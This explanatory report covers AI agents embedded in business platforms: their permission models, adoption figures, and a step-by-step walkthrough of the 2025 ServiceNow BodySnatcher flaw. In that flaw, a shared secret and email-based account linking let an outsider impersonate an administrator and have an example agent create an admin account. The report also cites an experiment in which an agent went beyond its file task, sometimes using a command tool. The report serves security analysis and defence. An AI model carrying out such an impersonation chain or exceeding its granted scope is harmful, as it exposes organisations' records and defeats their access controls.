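# AI agents built into business software: how they can make security flaws worse, and how common such flaws may be

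## Business platforms, their AI agents and where the agents' permissions come from

A business platform is software that holds an organisation's customer, staff, finance or IT records and runs the workflows that act on them. It usually runs in the vendor's cloud. Salesforce is best known for customer records, Workday for staff and payroll, SAP for finance and supply chains, and ServiceNow for IT faults and requests. Microsoft sells business platforms alongside its office software. Customers of one vendor share the same code, but each has its own data and settings, held in what ServiceNow calls an instance and Salesforce an org. Within it, each user account has roles that determine which records its holder can see and change.

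Chatbots came to these platforms well before agents did. ServiceNow's Virtual Agent matches an employee's sentence to a predefined workflow called a topic. Willing (2026) explained in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* that a topic can perform only the actions its developers have allowed. An assistant that only answers questions uses a language model to compose replies from company documents. It can write more freely than Virtual Agent, but it can't take actions, so a mistake only produces a wrong answer.

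An embedded agent is an AI agent that a platform's vendor supplies, or lets customers build, inside the platform, and that can call tools as well as answer questions. A tool is any function the agent can start, from a database search to a whole workflow. Microsoft's documentation lists four parts of an agent: a language model that makes decisions, an orchestration layer that runs the cycle of reasoning and action, memory, and tools. The cycle distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes it formally. At each step, the agent receives a partial view of its surroundings and updates its memory with that view and the result of its last action. The model then generates a plan and uses it to select the next action, so developers don't write out the sequence of steps in advance. This flexibility suits untidy problems,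 and ServiceNow's *What is agentic AI?* advises customers to keep simpler automation for predictable, high-volume work. The flexibility also means that an error can change a record, and that text from an outsider can steer the model (prompt injection).

The agent layer is everything vendors add to a business platform to make AI agents work. It consists of the model, the planner, the tools, the identities under which agents act, the connectors, and the interfaces through which people and other software call the agents. A connector is a standing link that lets one system read from or act in another, usually using a stored credential.

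### An employee orders a laptop

After a joint demonstration with ServiceNow in 2024, Microsoft described an ordinary use of the two companies' AI tools. A fictional employee, Daniela, has a laptop that keeps crashing, so in a Teams chat she tells Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to order a new one. Copilot passes the request and its context to Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features (called ServiceNow Otto in the company's 2026 documentation). Daniela clicks a button to start the order, chooses a model and screen size, confirms the delivery address and gets a summary that she can submit or change.

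ServiceNow must first establish which of its users is typing in Teams. This step is authentication, which means confirming who or what is making a request. In the manual version, the employee chooses to link their chat and ServiceNow accounts, logs in to ServiceNow and confirms (ServiceNow 2025). An administrator can also switch on automatic linking. ServiceNow then compares the email address of the chat account with those in its own user profiles and accepts a match as authentication, with no further prompt, according to ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2025). It therefore relies on the chat tool to have checked who the employee is. Authorization is a separate step, in which the platform decides whether the identified user may do what was requested.

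Next a planner, which ServiceNow calls the AI Agent Orchestrator, picks an agent. If more than about eight to ten agents are available for a workflow, another component shortens the list before planning starts, according to ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* (2026). The planner breaks the goal into smaller tasks and hands them to agents, each of which chooses among its own tools and reports back. The choices of agent and tool both depend largely on text written in ordinary language. *AI Agent tools*, a guide for customers by Chen, a ServiceNow employee, notes that the orchestrator considers a tool's name and description when deciding whether and how to use it.

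ServiceNow supplies a ready-made agent for ordering from the company's catalogue. ServiceNow's *Catalog AI agent* (2026) lists six steps: the agent finds the catalogue item, shows the values it has filled in and waits for approval, collects the missing details one at a time, prepares the request, displays it for confirmation, and submits it. The agent's tools are scripts, such as one that fetches the details of the catalogue entry and another that submits the order. Other vendors' agents cannot use this agent by default, but an administrator can change that.

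The submission creates a series of records in ServiceNow, while the chat stays in Teams. ServiceNow Community's *Requested Item & Catalog Task Workflow* (2025) distinguishes the request (the whole order) from the requested item (the laptop) and the catalog task (the work needed to supply it). If the company requires approval, the platform creates the task only after that approval is given, according to ServiceNow's *View and edit a catalog task* (2026). The agent replaces the order form, but its submission starts the older workflow, which still includes the manager's approval.

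### Whose permissions the agent uses

Nearly every employee may order a laptop, so in Daniela's case it hardly matters whose permissions the agent uses. It would matter a great deal if the request were to open a colleague's personnel file or change a supplier's bank details.

Software that acts across systems usually presents an access token instead of the user's password. The token is a credential that lets the software act within stated limits, called scopes. For example, a token might permit only reading a calendar for an hour. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, gives the reasons for this design. A person who has given several programs the same password cannot withdraw it from one without withdrawing it from all, and a break-in at any of them exposes everything the password protects. How much a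 token limits the damage depends on how narrow its scopes are, and the scopes depend on whose authority the agent acts under.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses the permissions of the user who makes the request. ServiceNow calls this "dynamic user" and makes it the default for its agents (*Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, 2025). Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, does the same for agents that serve a company's own staff (*Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*). In Microsoft's version, a service exchanges the user's token for a new one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions. If the user lacks a permission the task needs, the step fails. Some of Microsoft's agents also have their own permissions. For these, Microsoft applies an intersection rule, under which an agent with permission to read certain items still cannot read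 them for a user who lacks that permission.

Borrowing the user's permissions protects records from people with few rights. It does less when the user is an administrator, because the agent then receives an administrator's powers even for a trivial task. ServiceNow's remedy is role masking, which limits the agent to a list of roles. Masks can be set on both the workflow and the agent. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026), the agent runs with only those of the user's roles that both masks permit, so a mask can never add roles. Administrators have to configure the masks, however, and without one the agent inherits all of the user's roles.

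ServiceNow defines the dynamic user as the identity of whoever or whatever invokes the agent, which may be a workflow or another agent. If an administrator has given a workflow a powerful fixed account, an agent further down the chain that takes its permissions from the dynamic user can get that account's permissions, even if the person who started the chain had far fewer.

An agent can also have its own account. Microsoft expects this of agents that work in the background, such as one that watches network logs, because there is no signed-in user whose permissions they could borrow. The ServiceNow equivalent is an "AI user" with a fixed set of roles, to which masking does not apply. ServiceNow states that a run that would fail under a less privileged asker's own identity will succeed under an AI user with higher roles, which is the purpose of the feature. The platform does check whether the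 asker may call the agent, but the list that governs this does not limit what the agent can do once it is running. Administrators mistake the list for such a limit often enough that ServiceNow warns against it.

Salesforce uses this arrangement for service agents, which talk to a company's customers by chat or email. Since the agent's account can see many customers' data, the code of each action must tell the customers apart. Salesforce gives the example of a shopper who asks about an order. The agent first verifies the shopper, for instance with a one-time password sent to a known email address, and the system stores the customer's identity in a variable. The order lookup reads the identity from that variable, retrieves only that customer's orders, and returns the one whose number the shopper gave. The shopper can supply the order number but must not be able to set the identity. If the developer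 doesn't limit the lookup to the verified customer's orders, the agent will fetch a stranger's order, because its account has permission to read it. A program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority is called a confused deputy.

The remaining source of authority is a credential stored in a connector. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the employee who builds an agent (the "maker") can connect it to another system under the maker's own login. Everyone who later uses the agent acts through that connection. Microsoft warns that this might let users retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Both this option and the safer one, in which each user signs in, are on by default. The same pattern appears when an outside company's software connects to a platform. Elastic, a search software company, published an example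 in which its agent uses a stored credential to look up an employee's current computer in ServiceNow and order a replacement from the ServiceNow catalogue. ServiceNow checks the rights of the account behind the credential and receives the employee's name only as a detail of the query. An outside agent does not have to work this way. BMC's *Submitting a ServiceNow catalog request in Microsoft Teams* describes a similar laptop order in which the requester's own ServiceNow roles still apply.

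The choice also affects what an investigator can reconstruct later. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, notes in its documentation that when an agent acts under a borrowed identity, the audit log attributes its actions to the person who triggered them. If the agent has its own account, the log attributes the actions to the agent, and a separate entry has to record who or what triggered it.

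### Why agents end up with more than a task needs

Least privilege has been a rule in security engineering since 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among their principles for protecting information in computers. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted from the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). Vendors endorse the rule. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* recommends starting from a minimum profile and notes that new agents have no permissions until somebody grants them. But Goel (2026) observes in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that in practice agents often receive more authority than their tasks require, partly because tools are available only in coarse-grained form.

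Makers use their own credentials partly because setup is easier. In January 2026 Duffy (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum how to let colleagues get answers that included ServiceNow data. Duffy had read-only access, considered that sufficient, and wanted the agent to use it for everyone. Maker-provided credentials solved the problem. The blog It Ain't Boring reports that a connection would not accept the user's own sign-in, but that after a switch to the maker's credentials "it just worked". Two anecdotes cannot show how common the habit is, but they do show an incentive to choose the broader setting, which makes an error message go away and has no visible downside.

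Agents are also more useful when they can do things the asker cannot. An agent limited to the asker's own permissions saves typing, but one that can also check a stock level the asker cannot see saves a second person's time. Chen recommends the AI user when the agent needs permissions greater than or different from those of the person who invokes it. An agent meant for many tasks has even more excess permissions. If one agent handles laptop orders, password resets and new starters' accounts, its own account must hold the permissions for all of them, and most are unnecessary during a laptop order. Splitting it into three agents would fix that, but would require maintaining three sets of roles and a planner that chooses correctly among the agents.

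Narrow permissions have drawbacks that customers notice at once. Microsoft cautions that when an administrator bans maker-provided credentials, every affected agent immediately starts asking its users to sign in, and scheduled agents fail because nobody is there to sign in. ServiceNow explains that on its platform, the access lists of all the components in a chain must be compatible, and one mismatch stops the run. Glean adds that short-lived tokens can expire and cause a background agent to fail silently.

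The harm from broad permissions is harder to see, because it appears only when something goes wrong. A small experiment by Goel gives some idea of it. Goel built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, including one that runs arbitrary system commands, and gave it a task that required only reading and writing files. The agent went beyond what the task required in four of ten runs, sometimes using the command tool, although this part of the test involved no attacker. Ten runs are very few, and the experiment tested only one model in a laboratory setup.

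Vendors offer human confirmation as a partial substitute for narrow permissions. ServiceNow calls it supervised mode, and Salesforce tells developers to require it for actions that alter data. Confirmation works well for catching a model's misunderstandings, but the person who confirms an action is often the person who requested it. If the agent has more rights than that person, confirmation doesn't stop them from deliberately misusing the agent's rights.

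### Vendor flaws, misconfigurations and how the public record treats them

The customer controls all the settings described so far, which affects who has to fix a security problem. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* describes security as a shared responsibility. Salesforce secures the underlying platform and supplies guardrails and standard actions, while the customer's administrators decide which data an agent can reach, what it may do and how it verifies people. A vendor flaw is a fault in the vendor's code, such as a login check that accepts a forged identity. The vendor has to repair it, and in a cloud service can often do so for all customers at once. A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting that the customer has chosen or left in place, such as an AI user with an administrator's roles. In that case the software works as documented, and each customer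 has to find and correct the setting.

Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. An unsafe default counts as a misconfiguration if the customer leaves it unchanged, even though the vendor chose it. When a customer's developer writes an order lookup that skips the identity check, the flaw is in code, but the vendor didn't write that code.

The public record covers flaws in vendors' products better than unsafe settings at individual companies. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and an unsafe setting at one company does not get one. Many records carry a CVSS score, a standard severity rating from 0 to 10 that reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, whether the attack needs a login or a victim's help, and how badly it affects the secrecy, correctness and availability of data.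 The base score, which is the one usually published, rates the flaw in the product generally and does not account for which agents a customer has switched on or what permissions those agents hold.

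## How far vendors have spread agents across their platforms

The number of organisations a flaw could harm through an agent depends on how many run agents and what permissions those agents have. Vendors publish many figures on this, but the figures cover at least five different stages of adoption.

ServiceNow's laptop-ordering agent, for example, is offered if customers can buy it, licensed if a company's contract includes it, and installed if its components are in the company's own instance. It is active if somebody has switched it on, so that people or other software can call it. It can act if its permissions let it submit the order, change a record or do something in another system. Without those permissions, it can only look things up.

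Fewer companies usually run an agent than buy the product that includes it, because companies buy products they never set up and test agents they never release. But a vendor can also put an agent into every customer's instance or switch it on by default, and then more companies have it than chose it. ServiceNow, for example, had shipped the agent involved in its 2025 flaw to all customers.

### What Salesforce and ServiceNow report

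Salesforce reported in December 2025 that it had closed more than 18,500 Agentforce deals since launch, according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*. More than 9,500 of them, about half, were paid. Salesforce also said that the number of accounts in production, meaning customers whose agents serve real users and not just testers, rose 70% in a quarter, but it didn't say how many there were.

The deal count also probably includes some customers more than once, because half of the bookings for Agentforce and Data 360, Salesforce's data product, came from existing customers who expanded their purchases.

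Revenue is a poor substitute for a customer count because it can grow when more companies buy agents or when the same companies spend more. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in that quarter. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it exceeded $1.5 billion by the second quarter of the company's 2027 fiscal year. In December 2026 Salesforce stopped publishing the figure. It now reports the number of completed tasks, which was 7.2 billion in the latest quarter, up from a recalculated 4 billion in the quarter before.

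That is growth of 80%, but a few very busy customers could account for much of it. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) also describes the count as covering Salesforce's AI features as well as its agents. The company's main revenue categories don't separate out agents either. Salesforce (2026) now divides its revenue disclosures into "Agentforce Apps" and a second category for data, platform and other products, so its long-established applications share a heading with its agents.

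ServiceNow's figures are also incomplete. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ServiceNow (2026) said that agentic deployments had increased ninefold in nine months, but it didn't give the starting number. According to a translated transcript of the next earnings call, 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), customers' use of agents in production had grown more than thirteenfold in a year. The transcript also includes one actual count, of more than 100 customers using what ServiceNow calls AI specialists, which are agents that take over a defined job, such as first-line IT support.

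A hundred customers is a small number for ServiceNow, which had 680 customers with contracts worth over $5 million a year at the end of September. Even if all hundred were in that group, they would make up only about 15% of it. But specialists are a new product, and versions for IT operations, staff services and customer records were due for general release in the fourth quarter. The count also excludes customers who use ServiceNow's older ready-made agents or have built their own.

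The table sorts both companies' figures by stage.

| Stage | Salesforce | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | Agentforce "deeply embedded across every application" (2026) | Ready-made agents, AI specialists and tools for building agents |
| Licensed | Over 18,500 deals, over 9,500 of them paid (December 2025) | AI contracts expected to exceed $1.7 billion in annual value by the end of 2026 |
| Installed | No separate figure in these results | No separate figure in these results |
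| Active | Accounts in production up 70% in a quarter (December 2025); 7.2 billion tasks in a quarter (December 2026) | Over 100 customers using AI specialists; use of agents in production up more than thirteenfold in a year (October 2026) |
| Able to write or act elsewhere | Not separated from agents that only read | Not separated from agents that only read |
| Outside AI products that connect | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude | ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise |

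The "able to act" row matters most for security, but it has no numbers. Some customers have reached that stage. ServiceNow's first-line support specialist resolves incidents on its own, which would be hard to do without changing records. The company also described an Asian telecoms operator with more than 130,000 employees and contractors that is introducing a service desk that works without human handling and is expected to deal with 70,000 IT requests and 6,000 staff enquiries a year. The operator counts as only one customer, but a compromise of its agents could affect far more people than one at a small firm.

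Salesforce launched its ChatGPT connection, shown in the last row of the table, in December 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that the connection lets salespeople update their records by talking to ChatGPT and also links to OpenAI's autonomous agents. A company could therefore have an agent changing its Salesforce records without buying Agentforce. Such an agent runs outside the platform, so it isn't embedded, but it connects through interfaces that belong to the agent layer. A Salesforce executive said that the permissions and controls a company has already set up also apply to these connections. That is less reassuring when the person talking to ChatGPT has broad permissions, as an administrator does.

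Adding up the vendors' customer counts would also be a mistake, because large companies tend to run several platforms and would be counted once for each vendor. The laptop order that began in Microsoft Teams and ended in ServiceNow, for example, used two vendors' platforms.

### Gartner's 40% forecast

The most familiar figure is a forecast from Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm. In August 2025 it predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time. Further down, the same press release gives the figure as "up to 40%", which would also be true if the share turned out much lower. People who repeat the forecast tend to leave out "up to". Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Your SaaS and Data in the Age of AI Agents* (2026), for example, gives the figure as 40% when it uses the forecast to introduce a security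 product.

Gartner was counting applications, not organisations. If four in ten business applications on the market included an agent, the forecast would be correct even if every large company used at least one of those applications and none had switched the agent on. The forecast concerns how widely agents are offered, which can increase quickly because one vendor's release can add agents to a whole family of products at once.

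Gartner distinguished agents from assistants. It expected nearly all enterprise applications to have an assistant by the end of 2025, and called labelling assistants as agents "agentwashing". A count based on vendors' labels would therefore be too high.

Developments since then fit the direction of the forecast. Salesforce describes its agents as part of every application it sells, and ServiceNow has been releasing agents for one department after another. It is harder to say whether the share has reached 40%, because Gartner's press release does not list the applications the forecast covers, and a different list would give a different percentage. Knowing the share would do little to help estimate how many companies are exposed, and surveys of the companies themselves are more useful for that.

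### What surveys of firms find

Statistical offices ask about AI use in general, from data analysis to drafting emails. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May, 19.8% of U.S. firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, as had 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. The share for all firms has probably risen slightly since, because between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months. Such plans have been fairly accurate before. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms had such plans at the start of 2025, and that adoption by the end of June was in line with them.

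Figures are higher in the UK, where the Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees used at least one AI technology.

Other American estimates run much higher, partly because of how they weight firms. TechInformed, a technology news site, uses the Federal Reserve's tables to explain how one estimate can be 18% and another 78%. The lower figure counts every firm equally, while the higher one weights firms by employment, so a company with 10,000 workers counts a thousand times as much as one with ten. Firms with 250 or more employees are only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workers, and they adopt AI earlier.

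But weighting can't explain the whole gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports figures from the same survey of 18% of firms unweighted and 32% weighted by employment. Other differences, such as the wording of the questions or the choice of firms, must account for the rest of the gap between 32% and 78%.

Large firms matter most for business platforms. According to the working paper, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. Among firms of all sizes that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing is the most common, at 52%, and IT is at 41%. Salesforce and ServiceNow are best known for those functions, but a firm can use AI in its sales department without using a Salesforce agent.

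Canada comes closest to an official figure on agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses had used AI in the previous year, and that 28.2% of those had used virtual agents or chatbots. Multiplying the two gives about 5% of all businesses. But this category includes chatbots that only answer questions about opening hours, and businesses might have put agents that sort incoming invoices in a different category. Statistics Canada also asked only about AI used to produce goods or deliver services, so the figure may leave out agents that handle internal IT or staff requests. The share of businesses with embedded agents could therefore be higher or lower than 5%.

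Private surveys do cover agents, but their samples differ from the Census Bureau's. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The organisations surveyed probably use AI more than the average firm does. Nearly nine in ten respondents in the full sample said that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, a far higher share than the Census Bureau found even among firms with at least 250 employees.

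Surveying certain industries can also raise the adoption figure. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that about 44% of executives at large and growing Canadian companies that sell software to other businesses said their companies had adopted agentic AI. That is more than twice the share of all Canadian businesses that use AI of any kind, although the headline describes adoption as slow. The higher share isn't surprising for software companies.

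Respondents may also not know the answer. On ServiceNow's October call, its chief executive said that 94% of enterprises report that they can't see all the AI they run, and that 88% can't tell employees' personal AI accounts from company ones. He was promoting a product that finds and lists a company's AI systems, so his figures deserve some suspicion. But a separate Gartner survey found that roughly 11% of organisations did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025. An executive who doesn't know what the company spends on AI is also unlikely to know about an agent that a finance employee built in an afternoon.

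### Agents that nobody uses

Most of the vendors' activity figures measure how much work agents do. Such figures are sensible to report to investors, but they leave out dormant agents, which nobody uses any more but which are still switched on and hold their permissions.

Palo Alto Networks describes how dormant agents come about. A business team starts a trial, for instance to automate part of customer support, and gives the agent access to the whole customer database to avoid delays. The trial ends, but nobody removes the agent. Months later it can still reach customers' personal data, and the security department may never have reviewed it. The company says it recently helped one customer find hundreds of such agents. That is only one case, reported by a firm that sells a tool for finding dormant agents, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The mechanism is still plausible, because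 deleting an old agent, like cancelling a former employee's account, brings no immediate reward.

Dormant agents belong in the exposed population because an attacker doesn't need an agent to be popular. The agent has to respond when something calls it, and it has to have permissions worth using. An agent that completed no tasks last quarter can meet both conditions. Its owner is also less likely to notice a problem, having stopped paying attention to it. (An alert security team might find the opposite, since any activity at all from an unused agent is suspicious, but only if the team knows that the agent exists.)

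When an agent arrives switched on, a customer who never asked for it has little reason to check it. The danger depends on what the agent can do on arrival. A new Salesforce agent starts without permissions, so it can be active but unable to act. An agent that comes with working tools and roles could act from the first day. Agents that are installed but switched off should be counted separately, because an attacker would first have to find a way to turn them on.

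Usage figures and surveys are therefore likely to miss some exposed companies. A manager whose company ran one trial last year and dropped it will probably tell McKinsey that the company isn't scaling agents, but the company is still exposed if nobody removed the trial agent.

### Large organisations with an agent that can write

None of these sources measures the share of large organisations that have at least one embedded agent with write access. The closest figure is McKinsey's 40%, which needs several corrections.

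Many companies' agents write software and don't handle customer or staff records. McKinsey found that 40% of respondents from larger organisations were scaling agents of some kind, and 31% were scaling coding agents. Among these respondents, the share scaling agents outside coding is therefore between 9% and 40%. It would be 9% if all those scaling coding agents used agents only for coding, and 40% if everyone scaling agents was also scaling some outside coding.

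Some of the remaining agents can only read, and some run on systems the company built itself rather than on a vendor's platform, so excluding them would lower the figure. It would be higher, perhaps much higher, if it included organisations with small trials, forgotten agents or agents that came with the platform, since an organisation needs only one agent to be counted. McKinsey's respondents also seem keener on AI than most, which suggests that the figure for all large organisations is lower than for the sample.

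On this evidence, it would be surprising if fewer than one in ten large organisations had an embedded agent with write access in late 2026, but the available figures are too imprecise to tell whether the share is closer to 15% or 60%. Vendors could find out much more easily. ServiceNow, for example, has introduced AI Passport, a record for each agent that lists its owner, the data it can reach and what it may do. ServiceNow could work out the share on its own platform by counting the customers that have at least one active agent allowed to change records.

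## One case in full: the 2025 ServiceNow impersonation flaw

In October 2025 Aaron Costello, who leads security research at AppOmni, found a way for an outsider without an account or password to take over a company's ServiceNow instance. AppOmni sells security software for business platforms, including ServiceNow. Costello named the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-12420. It arose from the way several parts of the platform worked together, some older than its AI agents.

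### From a chat message to an administrator account

External chat tools such as Slack and Microsoft Teams connect to ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, through an interface called the Virtual Agent API, so employees can order hardware or report a fault without logging in to ServiceNow. All chat tools call the same interface, according to Costello's account of the flaw for AppOmni. ServiceNow keeps a record called a provider for each tool, which determines how ServiceNow checks and translates that tool's messages.

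ServiceNow has to identify both the tool calling it and the person using that tool. A tool can prove its identity with a fixed secret, which works like a password and is stored in the provider. The secret doesn't identify the person, so ServiceNow uses account linking to match the chat user to an employee.

When ServiceNow extended the interface to AI agents, its Now Assist AI Agents application added new providers. These providers used the same secret in every customer's instance, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could contact any instance where these providers were active and pose as an approved tool. The secret gave no special rights by itself, because ServiceNow still treated the sender as an unknown outsider.

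Account linking removed that protection. The new providers linked accounts automatically by email address. They relied on the chat tool to verify the user and didn't require a second proof, such as a code from the employee's phone. An attacker with the shared secret could therefore pose as the tool and supply any employee's address. ServiceNow would then treat the rest of the conversation as coming from that employee, bypassing the company's normal login page and its checks. Costello assumes that ServiceNow chose this design to spare users extra steps.

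ServiceNow had created these providers so that other companies' AI agents could pass work to its own. It had also built a separate interface for that purpose, which accepted only callers with a ServiceNow account. Costello found that the separate interface did little more than translate each request into Virtual Agent's format and put it in its queue, where an internal topic started the requested agent. Requests from the chat interface, which didn't require an account, could reach the same topic and so bypass the account check.

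Customers would have had trouble spotting this. ServiceNow doesn't let them open the internal topic in its design tool, and Costello had to infer some of the topic's steps from the code around it. An agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user named in the request had the necessary permissions, even if the company had never deployed the agent or had forgotten about it. Costello writes that people generally believed someone first had to deploy an agent to a channel with Now Assist switched on.

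The last part was an agent powerful enough to be useful to an attacker. ServiceNow shipped several example agents with the application, and one could create records in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records, so this agent could create an account and make it an administrator. Costello showed that it would do this for an outsider impersonating an administrator. The agent asked for confirmation, but this didn't stop the attack because it asked in the impersonated user's conversation, which the attacker controlled.

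Some news reports describe this differently. The Stack wrote that attackers could create rogue agents, and Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) says that they could create a malicious one. In Costello's demonstration, the attacker used an agent that ServiceNow had supplied, and created an account with it. The agent carried out a plainly worded request from someone the platform had wrongly identified as an administrator, so the attacker didn't have to trick the model with hidden text, as in a prompt injection.

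### What the agents added

Costello also considered what the secret and the weak linking would have allowed without the agents. Some companies let Virtual Agent pass a conversation to a human. At those companies, an attacker could have posed as a colleague and asked IT support staff, for instance, to set up an account for a contractor. The reply would have gone to a fixed address that the attacker didn't control, so the conversation would have been one-way. Costello judged the risk from these problems alone to be "relatively minimal". A busy support worker might still have fallen for such a message, but the attack would have depended on that mistake.

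With the agents, an outsider could gain administrator rights without anyone inside the company making a mistake, and could then reach nearly everything the company kept in ServiceNow. The one-way channel was also much less of an obstacle, because an agent could finish a task even if the attacker never saw its replies. Costello stresses that creating an account was only one example of what an attacker could do. He also argues that requiring everyone to log in through the company's central sign-on system would not have been a reliable defence, because an attacker could have told the agent to change the settings that enforced it.

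Costello's comparison is limited because the insecure providers came with the agent application, so customers without that application would not have had those providers. The "relatively minimal" risk therefore applies to a hypothetical platform with the new providers but no agents behind them. In this case the agent layer both introduced the flaw and made it worse. The estimate is also his own judgment, though he gives specific and plausible reasons for it.

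The damage depended on whom the attacker impersonated. According to ServiceNow's description in the CVE record, published by MITRE (2026), the attacker could carry out only the operations that the impersonated user "is entitled to perform". An attacker impersonating an ordinary employee might have been able to do little more than order a laptop, unless the company also had agents with powerful accounts of their own. An attacker impersonating an administrator could do far more, and the work email address needed to impersonate one is rarely secret. Costello told TechInformed that the danger also grew with the number of agents a company had built for powerful or sensitive actions.

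The number of companies exposed is less clear. Costello told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because ServiceNow gave all of them the example agent by default. In his written account, he made a narrower claim, that the example agents arrived when a customer installed the agent application. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), a warning from Thailand's national computer emergency team, notes that 85% of Fortune 500 companies use ServiceNow. But that figure is for the whole platform, so it includes companies that may never have installed the agents.

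AppOmni's own figure is more relevant. Costello writes that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers used the affected applications. But AppOmni didn't say how many Fortune 100 customers it has, and companies that pay for this kind of security product may differ from those that don't. Costello told The Stack that the number of companies matters less than their size. He said the companies that use these agents tend to be large banks, drug makers and technology providers, and an attacker could reach most of the data by breaking into a few of the biggest.

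### The fix and the official record

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow that day updated most of the instances it hosts and gave patches to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. Cloud customers didn't have to do anything, according to AppOmni. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) lists the first safe versions of the two affected components as 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 for Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 for the Virtual Agent API.

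ServiceNow emailed its customers on the day of the fix, but the public found out much later. The Stack reports that the company kept its short advisory on a portal that only customers could open. ServiceNow reserved the CVE number on 28 October, before the fix, but did not publish the record until 12 January 2026, 74 days after the fix. It told Costello that it had waited to give customers who host the software themselves time to install the patch. That is a sound reason, since publishing the details earlier would have helped attackers find unpatched systems. The delay also meant that for more than two months, anyone using the public catalogue to count serious flaws in agent platforms would have missed this one.

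ServiceNow said it knew of no case where anyone had exploited the flaw against a customer's instance, according to Red Hot Cyber's *ServiceNow AI Vulnerability CVE-2025-12420* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 January.

This is more reassuring if an attack would have left clear traces. Costello told TechInformed that the logs of agent conversations don't show whether someone impersonated the user. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address in the transaction logs or a new account with an email address from outside the company. ServiceNow can look for these signs in the instances it hosts, but for the others it relies largely on customers to notice and report them. It seems likely that nobody used the flaw on a large scale, but a few careful intrusions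 could have gone unnoticed.

*Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), an entry in GCVE's vulnerability database that combines data from several catalogues, lists an exploit-prediction score of 0.53 for 8 November 2026. This means an estimated 53% chance that someone would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, higher than the estimate for almost 99% of rated flaws. The score is a statistical forecast and does not show that any attacks occurred. ServiceNow had patched most of its hosted instances a year earlier, so any successful attack would probably have been on a customer that had not updated its own copy.

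ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, which counts as critical. GCVE also lists a score of 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because ServiceNow used version 4.0 of the scale and the database used version 3.1. ServiceNow also rated the possible harm to other systems as high, while the database's rating treats the harm as confined to the flawed system. Costello's demonstration stayed within ServiceNow, but ThaiCERT warned that an attacker could move on to connected platforms such as Salesforce. Whether an attacker could do so would depend on each customer's connectors and the credentials stored in them.

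Catalogues also differ on the type of flaw. ServiceNow filed it under "execution with unnecessary privileges", a class for software that runs with more authority than its task needs. The US database, run by NIST (2026), lists the same class and attributes it to ServiceNow. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper authentication in ServiceNow Virtual Agent API and Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) instead lists it under improper authentication and rates it "high" rather than "critical".

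Each label fits part of the case. The shared secret and the email check were authentication failures that let the attacker in. The example agent had far more power than an example needs, which let the attacker turn the break-in into a takeover. A researcher who searched the official catalogue only for authentication flaws would miss BodySnatcher, even though the attack depended on one.

### What could come back

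ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. Either change would have stopped the attack Costello demonstrated. He calls them "point-in-time fixes" because customers and outside suppliers can make the same design choices in their own code.

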